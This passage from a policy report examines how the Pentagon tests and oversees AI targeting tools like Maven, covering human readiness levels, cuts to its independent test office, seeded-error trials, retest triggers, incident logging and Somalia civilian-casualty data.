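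The rules for operational tests are more detailed. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether they can "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". Part of the test data must stay hidden from the developers, which would let a programme plant errors the supplier has never seen.

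The manual has two gaps that matter for a tool like Maven. First, it does not apply to generative AI, so its procedures don't cover a language model that summarises intelligence for an officer. The Pentagon intended to extend it to generative AI once test methods had matured. Second, the manual leaves each programme to set its own pass mark. Unless a programme's requirements limit missed errors, its team could measure officers' reactions to unexpected behaviour, find that they miss 40% of errors, and still have followed the procedure.

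### Human readiness levels

A human readiness level is a rating from 1 to 9 of how ready a system is for the people who will use it. Levels 1 to 3 cover research and requirements, 4 to 6 cover prototypes and simulations, and 7 to 9 cover tests of the finished system with representative users and then its operational use. The rating complements the technology readiness level, which NASA created in the 1970s to track a technology from basic research to finished product.

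Researchers first proposed the idea in 2010, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards*. *Understanding Human Readiness Levels*, by Salazar, See and colleagues, describes a working group of nearly 30 people from government, industry and universities that began refining the scale in 2019. The group's work led to the standard ANSI/HFES 400-2021, published by the American National Standards Institute and the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES).

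The defence act for 2025 told the Pentagon to consider the standard for human readiness levels and to report those levels for all its major programmes (HFES, *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs*, 2025). The Pentagon adopted the standard in August 2025. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), an official says that the department previously had no way to quantify human readiness. According to the announcement, human and technology readiness levels should rise together. A programme at technology level 8 and human level 4 has nearly finished a product that few representative users have tried. Judi See, who led the writing of the standard, told Aerospace America that she expects the scale to appear in contracts.

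HFES's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021) defines human readiness as the readiness of a technology for its intended users. A high level therefore doesn't mean that a particular unit has enough officers, that they are trained and rested, or that they miss few errors. If each programme set its own pass mark, two targeting tools could both reach level 7 even though officers catch 95% of one tool's errors and 70% of the other's. The rating also applies to the system, users and setting that the testers examined, so it may no longer apply if the model changes or the pace increases.

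A level is still useful as a condition for approval. An official who asks for level 6 before production can expect to see results from people using the system, and can then ask for the miss rate. A more specific standard may follow. HFES's *Proposed Standard* describes plans for a standard on testing people and AI together, with its own classes of human-AI error, though the working group had only begun with an outline.

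### The Pentagon's independent test office since 2025

A programme that runs its own trial has an interest in passing it. After scandals including malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam, Congress created an independent office in 1983, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to check such results.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reported a reduction from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. A letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cited an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and reported that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The starting figures probably differ because the first counts people and the second counts posts, some of them vacant.

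The letter also reports that the number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173. There were about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cuts and nearly six after them. These ratios exclude service members and contractors. The order also ended contractor support.

These figures come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June. Remaining staff told the auditors they had more programmes to cover, some in unfamiliar fields. GAO also found that the office lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) highlights the main risk, that troops receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

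Hegseth's order cited an internal review that had found redundant work, and estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer, since the services still run their own tests. GAO's warning is about risk, relies partly on accounts from staff who remained after the cuts, and does not identify AI as a special problem. However, according to the letter, as of May 2026 the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the reorganisation. By the end of July it had also removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, so outsiders can no longer look up past findings there.

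Congress has required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, but a programme starting now shouldn't count on an outside check. The supplier shouldn't write the seeds or score the results. The programme can ask its service's operational test agency, or a unit with no stake in the tool, to do both.

### Which changes reopen the analysis

A successful trial describes one version of the tool, used by certain people at a certain pace. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that confidence in a system has to depend on continued work to maintain it, with new checks at intervals or after particular events. Most of them work in the Pentagon's AI office. The Pentagon's test manual similarly requires programme managers to define in advance which criteria will trigger new tests after fielding. For the targeting tool,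 the list might be:

| Change | What may no longer hold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New use, such as finding vehicles | Almost every requirement | Redo the hazard analysis and the trial |
| New region or data source | The tested conditions, or the independence of sources | Reopen the affected parts and run a trial with local cases |
| New or retrained model | Officers' knowledge of its typical errors | Repeat the trial; reopen the analysis if the model can do anything new |
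| Faster pace or fewer officers | The 20 minutes per recommendation | Reopen the analysis before the change |
| Repair that alters nothing officers see or can do | Probably nothing | Log it and run automated tests |

Somebody other than the supplier should decide whether a change belongs in the last row, because the supplier saves money by calling it minor.

Changes in pace and staffing are the easiest to miss because the software version stays the same. Ten officers who each review three recommendations an hour can handle 30. If four leave and a commander raises the limit per officer to keep the total at 30, each remaining officer has 12 minutes per case instead of 20. Gradual changes are even harder to notice. If the pace rises by 5% a month, the time per case falls from 20 minutes to about 11 within a year, although no single month's increase looks alarming. The programme should compare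 the current pace with the pace it tested, not with last month's.

Full trials take a lot of staff time when updates are frequent. At 1,000 hours per trial, monthly trials would occupy each of ten officers for more than 12 working days a month. One compromise is to run a smaller trial before each update. If the officers missed none of sixty seeds, that would show a miss rate below about 5%, which is enough to detect a serious decline.

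The programme could then continue planting seeds during normal service. Ten a day among 1,000 recommendations would give 300 in a month. If officers normally miss 10%, they should miss about 10 of the 100 seeds planted over ten days. Twenty or more misses would occur by chance in only about one such period in 500, so they would be a good reason to investigate.

Seeding a live system creates a hazard because an approved seed could become a real strike order. Software outside the tool would have to block every such order, and the team should include that block in its hazard analysis. If the team can't be sure the block will work, it should plant the seeds in a training copy of the system and accept that officers may behave differently there.

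### What to log and who should hear about incidents

For later investigators, and for anyone comparing one version with another, the log should contain:

- the versions of the model, data and settings in use
- what the officer's screen displayed, including warnings
- which evidence the officer opened, the decision and the time it took
- when each stop command was sent and when it took effect
- how many officers were on duty and how long they had been working
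- what the site turned out to be, once anyone knows

The last item is the hardest to collect, but it is also the most valuable because nobody can calculate an error rate without it. The Pentagon's manual also requires testers to help detect data drift, a gradual change in the input that makes a model less accurate, and to support returning to an earlier version if problems appear. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how operators accept the system's advice. Programmes should be careful about using these patterns to discipline individuals, since operators who expect punishment will learn to make their logs look normal.

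Incident reports need to reach people who can change the design, or they will get stuck, as the 2019 note about the Minab school did. For the invented tool, any officer should be able to report an incident or near miss from the same screen. A named engineer in the programme office then has a fixed time, perhaps three working days, to find out which oversight requirement failed or was missing. The engineer updates the hazard analysis, adds the error to those seeded in the next trial and tells the officer what happened.

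Secrecy often interrupts this process because the supplier's developers may not be allowed to read the report. They usually don't need the location or the name of the unit to know what to repair. A summary such as "The record was four years old, the conflicting source was not displayed, and the officer had three minutes" would be enough.

### Maven's early use in Somalia

Such records would also help settle whether AI in targeting has increased or reduced civilian deaths. The most direct public attempt to do so is the November 2026 Airwars investigation that also described the raid in Syria. In it, Shabibi compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. The numbers come from Airwars' archive, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

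| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Much of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The change in the last row, from about 9 of 64 strikes to a little over 30 of 153, could have arisen by chance.

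The underlying records also have limits. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the collection method may have changed within the second period. The same page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only reports that Airwars graded as fair or that US forces confirmed. The investigation's minimum for just four years is 104, so it must have used a broader set of reports or newer records.

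Even perfect counts could not isolate the effect of AI, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The "before" period therefore includes about nine months under the looser rules. Officers lower in the chain of command also gained authority to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

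Strikes after December 2017 did not necessarily use AI. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, and special operations troops in Somalia disconnected the early software. Maven might have contributed to the rise by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes. It might equally have had no effect, or have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused.

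Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That fairly answers those who say it did, including Palantir, which told the investigation that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. But the comparison is not good evidence that AI increased the harm per strike either.

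To isolate AI's effect on harm, researchers would need to know, for each strike, whether software found the target, which version was used, how long people reviewed the target and which rules applied. Someone who didn't know whether AI was involved would have to assess the harm. Researchers could then compare similar strikes from the same months with and without AI. The comparison would be fairer if units received the software at different, randomly chosen times.

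They would also need many strikes, about 600 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 20% in the share that harm civilians. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the US military's count up to the end of November. At that pace, Somalia alone would take more than ten years to provide the 1,200 strikes needed for two groups. The campaign in Iran, with more than 13,000 targets, could provide enough cases if the Pentagon kept the records and let researchers see them. Public information about the strikes in Somalia has become scarcer since US Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.
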